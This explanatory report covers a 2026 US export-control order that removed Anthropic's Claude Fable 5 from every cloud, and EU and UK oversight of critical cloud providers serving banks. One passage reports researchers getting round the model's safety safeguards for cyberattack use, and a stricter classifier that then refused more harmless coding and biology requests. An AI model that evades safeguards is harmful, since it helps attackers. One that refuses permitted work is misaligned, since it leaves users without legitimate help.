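A cautious estimate from Microsoft's files is that infrastructure caused between 15% and 37% of the company's severe AI incidents in spring 2025, depending on how one treats templates and overload. Most of the rest came from the model's serving software and settings. Model-layer faults are therefore common enough to matter, but the estimate covers only one company, counts incidents rather than lost hours, and may omit the largest cloud failures.

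Public records can't supply a similar figure for Claude or GPT, and the cloud providers' own notices don't fill the gap. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,087 public incident reports from AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, but extracts root causes only from Azure's 127. AWS explained its October 2025 failure in detail, but an outside researcher can't count on that for an ordinary incident.

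The records give even less evidence of whether a second cloud would have helped. Testing this would require comparing the same model on two clouds at the same moment, which none of these datasets does. Anthropic's post-mortem of its 2025 bugs is a rare exception because it compares three access routes.

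## What happened when a government order removed a model from every cloud?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and a European bank could buy it the same day from Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft. Three days later every data centre was working, but the bank could not get the model from any of the four companies because the US government had placed it under export controls, which restrict what American companies may send or show to foreigners.

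The order covered two products built on the same model. Fable 5, the only one that mattered to most European firms, was for general use and had strong safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

### From the launch to the return

The letter from the US Commerce Department reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. in New York (11:21 p.m. in Frankfurt), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It immediately barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

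CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. That distinction mattered to American customers, but a European bank would have lost the model even if Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly.

The cut-off took less than five hours. Pingoru recorded AWS's notice to Bedrock customers at 3:26 a.m. Frankfurt time on Saturday. Willison (2026) describes a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute through Anthropic's own interface. The script got its last answer at 3:57 a.m., and at 3:59 it received a 404 error and a message recommending Claude Opus 4.8.

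The controls lasted until 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on the large clouds "as quickly as possible", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). There was hardly any delay on Bedrock. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) includes an answer from the model at 8:50 a.m. Frankfurt time on 1 July. The same day, GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, announced in a post copied by traeai (2026) that Fable 5 was back in its Copilot assistant.

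Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry followed "soon after", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, but neither company seems to have published a date. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June, but not its withdrawal or return.

| Access route | On sale from | Withdrawn (Frankfurt time) | Working again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own interface | 9 June | 13 June, 3:59 a.m. for Willison | 1 July |
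| Amazon Bedrock | 9 June | 13 June, notice at 3:26 a.m. | 1 July, by 8:50 a.m. |
| GitHub Copilot | 9 June | 12 June by GitHub's date, time not published | 1 July |
| Google Cloud | 9 June | Time not published | Soon after 1 July, date not published |
| Microsoft Foundry | 9 June | Time not published | Soon after 1 July, date not published |

A bank that used Fable 5 on Bedrock lost access to it for about 18 days (437 hours), including 12 full working days. That alone would cut the year's availability to 95%. The interruption was about ten times as long as the 44 hours a year that the earlier downtime example allowed for the whole model layer.

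AWS's status records show a much shorter interruption. On 15 June AWS told customers in a single notice that both models were still unavailable in every region and that it was "resolving" the event. Pingoru then logged an incident of three days and 16 hours, about a fifth of the real interruption. The outage also may not have counted against AWS's uptime promise, which covers 500 errors. If Bedrock rejected requests with a 404, as Anthropic's interface did, its measured availability stayed at 100%.

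### A licence requirement for one company

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, its export-control bureau can send such a letter to tell one company, in confidence, that the company now needs a licence to export a particular item. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter, and Bloomberg published its text on 16 June.

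According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, and for giving any foreign person access to them anywhere in the world. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

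Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations' definition of a foreign person includes companies incorporated outside the United States. A bank incorporated in Frankfurt was therefore itself a foreign person, regardless of where its servers were or who worked for it.

Hosting in the EU gave no protection because the US order restricted the model and the people who could use it. AWS had offered Fable 5 in its Stockholm region since launch day, and a bank that sent its loan files there could satisfy a rule about where it processes personal data. AWS still withdrew the model from Stockholm and every other region.

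A contract under German or Irish law would not have helped the bank either. It might entitle the bank to compensation or let it cancel, but it cannot give Anthropic or AWS an American export licence. The bank also could not rely on the usual notice before a model is retired. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives an end-of-life date no earlier than 9 June 2027, but such dates apply to planned retirements.

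The government's legal case was open to doubt. The letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires licences where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

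It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the bureau's powers to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the bureau lacked those powers.

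A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

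Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, 11 days after Anthropic complied with the order. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed. So even a customer with a good legal argument would have had to manage without the model in the meantime.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

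The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. The warning came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models. Mayer Brown criticized the legal reasoning but thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence.

One senior official called the order "a last resort" and told Politico that the government had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former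 AI adviser, called the issue serious but easy to resolve and said it was up to Anthropic to act next.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only a narrow weakness, and only verbally. In its view, other public models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It argued that if governments recalled models on such grounds, no frontier developer could release a new one. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

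Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took a similar view in an open letter. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws in software but "not uniquely good", and that the order had deprived defenders of useful tools.

Anthropic's later tests support part of its case. Every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. But Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique before the controls were lifted, so the order did change the product.

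### What still worked, and what customers had to change

The order named two models, and the rest of Anthropic's range stayed on sale. When GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot, it told customers that Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were unaffected. The clouds' other services also kept running. On 29 June, with Fable 5 still banned, Microsoft announced that Claude in Foundry had moved from preview to general availability, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

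A bank whose software specified Fable 5 by name could therefore switch to Opus 4.8 by changing one line, but finding every such line could take longer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check internal tools, sales platforms, coding software and automated agents, including products bought from vendors. The law firm warned in particular about software that automatically adopts the newest model. A bank with such software might have started using Fable 5 on 9 June without deciding to.

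It also advised disabling or rerouting those connections, checking that any substitute met internal policies, promises to customers and sector rules, and recording when access stopped and which model replaced the one removed. For a bank, approving the substitute is probably the slowest step. Most customers could skip that step in June 2026 because the obvious substitute was the model they had used the week before.

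That would be harder after a year, because by then the bank might have rewritten its instructions to suit the new model and given it longer tasks that the old model couldn't finish. The old model might also be close to retirement.

The substitute also worked only because the order was narrow. In February 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and its partners then had to stop using any of Anthropic's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. An export order that broad would also have taken Opus 4.8 away from the bank, leaving only other developers' models as substitutes.

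### The same model with a stricter filter

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the model was the same, but Anthropic had changed the classifiers that screen requests. Zheng (2026) explained this in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* to customers of Vercel, a web-hosting company that resells access to models. The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that it would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

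From the start, Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it made this safety margin larger than for any earlier model. Within days of the model's return, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Anthropic said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests. The published figures don't show how many harmless requests the filters blocked before the removal or after the return.

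Anthropic sends a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Zheng advised Vercel's customers to name substitute models for the gateway to try when Anthropic refused a request. In both cases a bank gets an answer from a model it may not have tested for that job. A bank that had evaluated Fable 5 on 10 June would have had to repeat at least some of its tests in July, although the model's name and weights were the same.

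The regions available on Bedrock had changed too. Classmethod found Fable 5 listed in Ireland on 1 July but no longer in Stockholm, where it had been on 10 June. Its request through the American route succeeded, but requests through the global route and to Bedrock's newer type of endpoint failed. These may have been first-day problems, but a European bank that switched its old configuration back on might have got errors.

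Future interventions may come before a launch. Anthropic promised the government more early access to models that matter for national security, and to their safeguards. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, and more widely in July. A late launch disrupts a bank less than a sudden withdrawal, because no working system stops. But early testing won't catch every weakness, and if someone found one after release, the Commerce Department could send another letter.

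### Who in Europe lost anything?

No public account seems to name a European firm that lost money or had to stop a service. The closest is a statement by Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, quoted by Bracy. He said British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. He named none of them, and stopping a test or a pilot is much less serious than stopping a service.

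Few firms can have depended on Fable 5, which was three days old. AWS was still rolling out access to customers, who first had to agree to share their data with Anthropic through a setting that did not yet appear in the AWS console. In GitHub Copilot, the model was off by default for business customers. Microsoft had promoted it for credit and risk assessment and for compliance work, but a bank that takes weeks or months to approve a model would not yet have been using it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", presumably meaning everyone who could have used it.

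During the ban, Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, wrote in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that he expected little short-term harm. He wrote that other models were good enough for most work, and named GPT-5.5 as comparable to Fable 5. He also thought that Europe was insulated for the moment because its public administration and critical infrastructure did not yet rely heavily on American models. He correctly predicted that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement.

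The small losses are weak evidence of what would happen if a similar order removed a model that banks had used for a year. They don't weaken the evidence about the order's reach, because one letter to one company removed a model from Anthropic's own services and all three large clouds, in Europe as well as America. For a failure of this kind, the share of downtime that hits both clouds, s in the earlier formula, is 100%, and a second cloud contract gives no protection. Nobody can estimate how often such failures will happen, because this was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

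### Calls to bring Anthropic to Europe

European politicians reacted more strongly than the losses would explain. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". His rival Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for European control over AI, so the demand came from both the centre and the far right. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued instead that Europe was better off without these models because their safeguards were too weak.

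Their complaint was partly about the order in which countries got access. On 26 June, four days before the controls ended, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. According to Shamir, the EU had got access to Anthropic's previous Mythos model earlier in the year, about two months after the first American organisations. He thinks such models are needed to find weaknesses in European infrastructure before attackers do.

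Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026), published the day the controls ended. If hosting means putting Anthropic's models in European data centres, the Stockholm region had already shown that this doesn't protect customers from a US order. Moving the company itself would be a much bigger step and might need American permission, because the letter treated sending the model abroad as an export.

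Shamir suggests a more indirect benefit. Anthropic is short of computing capacity, and if it needed European data centres and revenue, cutting Europe off would harm the US more. A reader commented on his article that the order relied on Anthropic's duty to obey the US government, wherever its machines were, and that Nvidia's large sales in China had delayed American controls on its chips but had not prevented them.

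## What do regulators of critical cloud providers monitor?

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had been on the EU's list of critical suppliers to the financial sector for almost seven months when they withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic, the model's developer, was not on the list. UK regulators began overseeing the same three cloud providers and Oracle on 13 July, a month after AWS told customers that the model was unavailable.

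A supervisor who asks one bank how it would manage without AWS learns little about how AWS runs its services, or how many other banks an AWS outage would stop at the same time. Both the EU and the UK therefore let financial authorities question the supplier directly, while each bank stays responsible for managing its own suppliers.

### How a supplier gets onto the EU list

Three EU agencies, together called the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), run the oversight that DORA created. They are the European Banking Authority (EBA), EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. The suppliers they designate are called critical information and communication technology (ICT) third-party providers, or CTPPs.

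The process of designating critical providers starts with the registers of technology contracts that banks and other financial firms keep under DORA. National supervisors send the combined data to the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) each year. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock lists its contract with AWS, while a bank that buys it directly from Anthropic lists Anthropic. The ESAs collected data from these registers for their first assessment, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

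DORA's legal text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), sets four criteria, and the ESAs must consider all of them:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of firms it serves and the size of their assets
- how important those firms are, including how many of them are systemically important institutions (ones whose failure could damage the financial system) and how far other firms depend on them
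- how much firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
- how hard the supplier would be to replace, either because there are few alternatives or because moving data and workloads would be slow, costly or risky

Broadly, a function is critical or important if its disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its licence. Each firm classifies its own functions. A bank would almost certainly count payments as critical or important, but not a tool that drafts marketing emails. It could reasonably classify software that summarises loan files either way. If most banks decided that such software was not critical or important, its supplier would score low on the third criterion however many customers it had.

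Having many customers is not enough to meet the other criteria either. Suppose one supplier runs the payment systems of 40 banks, including three of Europe's largest, and another sells a transcription tool to 400 small investment firms. The payments supplier is more likely to be designated as critical, because the investment firms could replace their tool within a week.

The ESAs then notify the suppliers they consider critical, and each has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement. According to Mondaq, the ESAs planned to send these notices by the end of July 2025. They published the final list on 18 November. Oversight must begin within a month of the final notice, and the supplier must tell its financial customers that it is on the list.

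Regulators can't designate some suppliers as critical. DORA exempts a financial group's internal IT company, financial firms that provide technology to other financial firms, and suppliers that work in only one member state for firms active only there. It also exempts suppliers already subject to certain central bank oversight.

A supplier that isn't on the list can apply to join it. The application costs €50,000, and the ESAs must answer within six months, according to EIOPA. They judge applications by the same four criteria. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, told a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had expressed interest in entering the framework (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026).

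### Nineteen companies, none of them only a model developer

The list that ESMA published has 19 names. The table groups them by their main business, which the official list does not do.

| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | AWS, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
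| Telecoms networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

The list of providers under oversight does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Several companies on the list do build AI models, and Google builds frontier models. A bank that uses Gemini through Google Cloud buys from a supplier under oversight whose own group trained the model, but if the bank uses Claude through Google Cloud, the supplier is under oversight and Anthropic, which trained the model, is not.

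DORA requires the ESAs to update the list every year. By 3 December 2026, just over a year after the first list, no newer one seems to have appeared, and Business Quarter was still citing the 19 names from November 2025. Officials at the Paris conference expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported only that DORA could "eventually" reach them.

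The ESAs designated European subsidiaries of the three large clouds: AWS's in Luxembourg, and Google Cloud's and Microsoft's in Ireland. For others, such as Bloomberg and Kyndryl, they designated the American company. EU financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. For the companies on the first list, that period ended in November 2026.

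A subsidiary gives the authorities a company to deal with in Europe, but cloud providers make many decisions about their software outside Europe. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. This doubt seems reasonable, since the AWS failure of October 2025 began in Northern Virginia and disrupted some functions that AWS provides worldwide. DORA allows inspections outside the EU only if the provider consents and the authorities of the country concerned do not object.

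### What a lead overseer examines

The lead overseer for each provider is whichever of the three ESAs is responsible for the group of customers with the most total assets. If the banks that use a provider hold €20 trillion, the insurers €6 trillion and the investment firms €2 trillion, the EBA is the lead overseer.

The lead overseer judges whether the provider has sound arrangements for managing the risks it may pose to financial firms. DORA names nine areas for it to assess. The law sets no minimum uptime for a cloud and does not require AWS to send the authorities a live record of errors. The questions in the table illustrate what each area could mean for Amazon Bedrock and are not the ESAs' own.

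| Area in the law | Question an examiner might ask AWS |
|---|---|
| Security, availability, continuity, scalability and quality of services, and protection of data | Can banks still log in if one region fails? |
| Physical security of premises and data centres | Who can enter the machine rooms in Frankfurt? |
| Risk management, continuity and recovery plans | How long would it take to restore the service elsewhere? |
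| Governance and lines of responsibility | Who has the authority to stop a faulty release? |
| Detecting, resolving and reporting incidents | How soon do banks hear about errors? |
| Portability of data and applications, and interoperability | Can a bank move its records to another cloud? |
| Testing of systems and controls | When did AWS last rehearse the loss of a region? |
| Audits | What did the auditors find, and has AWS fixed it? |
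| National and international standards | Which certificates cover Bedrock? |

A cloud provider can report a fault too late to help its customers. In May 2025, AWS posted nothing about the Claude 3.7 Sonnet errors on Bedrock until the fault had ended. The lead overseer could ask why, and whether banks had received an earlier warning by another channel.

The first area includes quality as well as availability, so the law lets examiners ask whether an AI service gives wrong answers, not only whether it fails to answer. Nothing public shows whether they have done so. Their assessment must focus mainly on services that support critical or important functions, though the lead overseer may look at others where necessary. If most banks don't treat Bedrock as supporting such functions, the overseer will probably examine AWS's databases and login service first.

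A joint examination team monitors each provider. Its members come from the ESAs and the national authorities that supervise the provider's customers, and an ESA official coordinates them. The ESAs have put their overseers in one joint directorate, so a provider whose lead overseer is the EBA doesn't deal with a completely different organisation from one assigned to ESMA.

Each year, the team assesses the provider's risks and drafts a plan for that year's examinations. The provider then has 15 days to explain how the plan might affect its customers outside finance. A hospital may use the same AWS service as a bank, for example, and a change made for the bank could interrupt the hospital's work. After the examinations, the lead overseer can issue recommendations and follow up on them.

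Once the plan is in force, a national authority may take measures concerning the provider only in agreement with the lead overseer, so AWS does not face 27 separate sets of demands. Arendt's *ESAs release guide on DORA oversight of critical third-party providers* explains that national authorities still supervise the banks. EBA's *ESAs publish guide on DORA Oversight activities* (2025) introduced the ESAs' guide in July 2025. The guide describes the procedure for outsiders but is not legally binding.

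### Documents, inspections and a limited fine

The lead overseer can demand information, investigate and inspect. In an investigation it may examine records, data and procedures in any medium, take certified copies and summon the provider's representatives, according to Springlex's *Article 38 General investigations* (2022). If AWS told its customers that a fault had lasted 20 minutes, examiners could ask for the internal logs to check the claim.

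The lead overseer can also recommend changes in any of the nine areas. Under DORA, these recommendations can cover how a provider introduces patches and updates, and the terms and technical arrangements that could create a single point of failure. For instance, the overseer might recommend that a cloud provider make its login service in Europe independent of an American region.

The lead overseer can recommend that a provider not enter into a planned subcontract only if the subcontractor is based outside the EU, the work concerns a critical or important function of a financial firm, and the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk to financial stability or to financial firms. Before issuing any recommendation, the lead overseer must give the provider 30 days to describe the likely effect on its other customers and suggest ways to limit it.

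A provider that refuses to hand over information, blocks an inspection or fails to report how it has acted on a recommendation faces a daily penalty. The lead overseer must first give it at least 30 days to comply. The penalty can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover and can run for up to six months. For a provider with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is up to €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months, which is half a percent of its annual turnover.

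A provider that answers every question but rejects the recommendation does not face the penalty. It has to give its reasons, and the authorities can make its refusal public, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA*. As a last resort, authorities can require financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts.

That last resort would be hard to use against a large cloud provider. A bank may need years to move its main systems, and an order to leave quickly could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. Publicity is probably the more credible threat, because a provider that openly rejected a safety recommendation would have to explain why to every bank negotiating a new contract.

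### What the first year has shown

Almost nothing is public about what the ESAs have examined since they published the list. The joint page on EIOPA's website explains the procedure and links to the rules, but it lists no completed examinations, findings or recommendations. Outsiders can't tell whether the lead overseers have examined any of the large clouds' AI services.

The ESAs planned to begin operational oversight in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two per provider, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Staff from national authorities also join the examination teams. AWS alone sells more than 200 services, so the teams have to choose a few to study closely.

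More information should come out over time. The ESAs must report every year to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission on how the oversight is working. Their Oversight Forum, which brings together the heads of the ESAs and senior national supervisors, must assess the year's findings across all the providers and propose benchmarks for the providers. Those benchmarks could eventually show what the authorities consider acceptable.

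The best public figure so far comes from banks' incident reports rather than from examinations of their suppliers. The first annual DORA report on these incidents attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. The regulators also described IT risk as highly interconnected and international. The share is large enough to justify overseeing suppliers directly, but it does not separate cloud failures from faults at other suppliers, such as a payroll company or a telephone network.

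### The UK starts with four

The UK calls a designated supplier a critical third party (CTP). The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company for 18 months because the Treasury had not designated any. It announced the first four on 10 July 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), and oversight began three days later.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the same AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft subsidiaries that the EU designated. It also names Oracle's British company, while the EU designated a Dutch one. The UK has not designated any stand-alone model developer, or the consultancies, telecoms companies and data providers on the EU's list, but the regulators expect the Treasury to consider further designations.

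Politicians have a more direct role in the UK than in the EU. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate and which to release, generally on the regulators' recommendation. It can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, and the FCA jointly oversee the designated suppliers.

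Most of the rules apply only to systemic third-party services, which are defined by the same test. For many customers, these services will be only part of what they buy from the provider, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. For example, AWS's login service could be systemic while Bedrock was not. The rules would then help a bank when a login failure cut it off from Claude, but mostly not when the fault was in Bedrock's own software. The regulators do not appear to have published a list of the services they regard as systemic.

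Six fundamental rules apply to every designated company. It must:

1. act with integrity
2. act with due skill, care and diligence
3. act prudently
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively
6. deal openly and cooperatively with each regulator, and disclose anything about itself that the regulator would reasonably expect to know

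The first five rules mainly concern systemic services, but the sixth covers everything the company offers. If Bedrock had a serious fault that the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about, AWS would have to tell them even if Bedrock were not a systemic service. But a company could easily read "reasonably expect" more narrowly than the regulators do.

These rules resemble the ones that banks follow, but a cloud company does not need the regulators' permission to do business. Angus McFadyen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the companies are "under oversight, not supervision". Designation does not certify a company's quality, and a bank must still do its own checks.

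### Tests and self-assessments

Policy statements PRA 16/24 and FCA 24/16, which the regulators published in November 2024, set out more detailed requirements for systemic services. These requirements cover governance, risk management, the supply chain, technology and cyber security, changes to services, incidents, and what happens when a customer leaves. The company must also map each systemic service by recording the people, technology, sites and suppliers it needs. It has 12 months from designation to do this, so the first four companies have until July 2027.

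For each systemic service, the company sets a maximum tolerable level of disruption. It then tests whether it could stay within that level in a severe but plausible situation. Suppose a cloud provider decided that its login service could be down for at most two hours. It might test what would happen if a whole region lost power and the backup copy was faulty. If the company needed five hours to recover, it would have to improve the service or justify a different limit to the regulators.

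The cloud provider sets its own limit on how long a service can be down, and a generous limit makes the test easier to pass, though regulators can challenge the figure. Because the rules are meant to protect the stability of the whole financial system, an individual bank may need its service back much sooner than the limit allows.

The company also prepares a playbook for incidents that affect the financial sector and rehearses it with some of its customers. These rehearsals might reveal problems that a technical test, such as restarting a database, would miss. For example, nobody at a bank may know whom to call, or 50 banks may all plan to phone the same account manager.

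Each company has to assess its own compliance in writing, send the assessment to the regulators, and give its financial customers a summary. An interim assessment is due within three months of designation, which for the first four companies meant by 13 October 2026, and a full one is due every year after that. None of the four companies' assessments seems to be public.

### One outage, two reporting chains

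Suppose a cloud provider's login service fails for three hours on a weekday morning and stops payments at a bank in Frankfurt and another in London. The provider must inform its customers in both countries, but the German and British financial authorities learn of the failure in different ways.

In Germany, the bank reports an incident to the financial supervisor if it decides the incident is major under DORA. Broadly, a major incident must affect critical services and cross at least two thresholds, such as more than two hours of downtime for a critical function or costs above €100,000. The bank sends its first report within four hours of that decision, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. It then sends further reports, and the national supervisor passes the reports on to the ESAs.

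DORA doesn't require a cloud provider to report incidents to its lead overseer, although the overseer can ask for its incident records. The provider may have to notify a national cybersecurity authority under NIS2, a separate EU directive, but that report doesn't automatically go to the financial supervisor. If 30 banks in ten countries report the same login failure, the authorities have to work out from the banks' reports that there was one event.

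In the UK, a critical cloud provider must report a failure directly to the regulators and the affected firms if it seriously disrupts a systemic service. The provider must also report any incident that seriously harms, or may seriously harm, the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of firms' assets, including their data. The regulators can therefore learn from one provider that many banks have the same problem.

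The UK reports come in three stages. The initial report gives the basic facts as soon as practicable, even if the cause is still unknown. An intermediate report follows when something significant changes, for example when engineers restore the service or discover that more customers are affected. The final report, after the incident, explains the cause and what the company will do to prevent a repeat. The rules set no deadline in hours for the initial report, so the regulators rely partly on the company's judgement of how soon it can report.

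| | EU (DORA) | UK (critical third parties) |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury, generally on the regulators' recommendation |
| Companies designated | 19 in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 |
| Who reports an incident to whom | The bank reports to its national supervisor, which informs the ESAs. The provider informs its customers. | The provider reports to the regulators and the affected firms |
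| What triggers the report | An incident that the bank classifies as major | Serious disruption of a systemic service, or actual or possible serious harm to firms' data and other assets |
| What the authorities assess | The provider's arrangements in nine areas, mainly for services behind critical or important functions | Compliance with the six fundamental rules and the detailed requirements, plus tests against the provider's own disruption limits |
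| Which subcontractors are covered | Those in the provider's subcontracting arrangements. The lead overseer can advise against some non-EU subcontracts. | Suppliers essential to a systemic service, through the provider's own management of its supply chain |
| What is published | The list of providers, an annual report on firms' incidents and, possibly, a provider's refusal to follow a recommendation | The list of providers and, possibly, formal criticism of one |
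| Main sanctions | Daily penalties for withholding cooperation and, as a last resort, orders to banks to stop using the service | Directions, public censure and restrictions on supplying services, but no fines |

Regulators in both the EU and the UK oversee subcontractors indirectly, through the designated provider. An EU examination team can ask AWS which companies it relies on and how it checks them, but it can't demand the same information from a subcontractor that the ESAs have not designated. Morgan Lewis suggests that the ESAs may watch these "fourth-party" suppliers more closely by assessing the designated providers' subcontracting procedures. In the UK, the designated company must identify its suppliers' weaknesses and show the regulators how it manages them.

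Whether a UK-designated cloud provider must file the three-stage incident report also depends on what counts as a systemic service. In the EU, a bank can report a major incident that starts at a supplier of any size, even one the ESAs have never considered for their list of critical providers. The UK duty is narrower, but the reports come from the company that knows most about the fault.

### Sharing information across the Channel

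British and European authorities agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical cloud providers. The memorandum of understanding was meant to reduce the risks from cyberattacks and web outages, according to *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (M and Young, 2026). The UK had not yet designated any providers as critical, but a person familiar with the Bank of England's thinking told M and Young that the agreement could still take effect.

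Before the ESAs could sign an agreement with the British authorities, they had to check that those authorities would protect confidential information as strictly as EU law requires. They judged the UK's rules equivalent. Without that judgement, a lead overseer that found a weakness in Google Cloud might have been unable to tell the Bank of England, even though banks in London used the same service.

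The agreement became more useful in July, when the UK designated three legal entities that the EU had also designated. UK and EU regulators can now compare what AWS tells each of them about the same outage, or avoid asking its engineers to run the same test twice. They have not said publicly whether they have done either.

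## Would these regulators notice a model failure?

Financial regulators would learn of a model failure mainly from the banks it affects. A developer such as Anthropic has no duty under DORA or the UK's critical third-party rules to tell regulators that its model has stopped, changed or disappeared. A cloud provider may have such a duty in the UK, but only for services whose failure could threaten the financial system.

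A UK bank must currently tell the PRA anything the PRA would reasonably expect to know. From 18 March 2027 it must also report incidents that exceed thresholds linked to consumer harm, market integrity and financial stability, according to Covington's *UK regulators finalise unified operational incident and third party reporting regime* (2026). One reason for the change, according to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026), is that many of the incidents firms report begin at their suppliers.

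| Who | Reports to | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bank in the EU | Its national supervisor | The incident affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds |
| Bank in the UK, from March 2027 | The PRA and FCA | The incident disrupts a service to someone outside the bank, or affects that person's data, and exceeds a regulator's threshold |
| Designated cloud in the UK | The regulators and affected firms | The incident seriously disrupts a systemic service, or may seriously harm firms' data or other assets |
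| Designated cloud in the EU | Its customers, but not automatically its lead overseer | The contract requires it |
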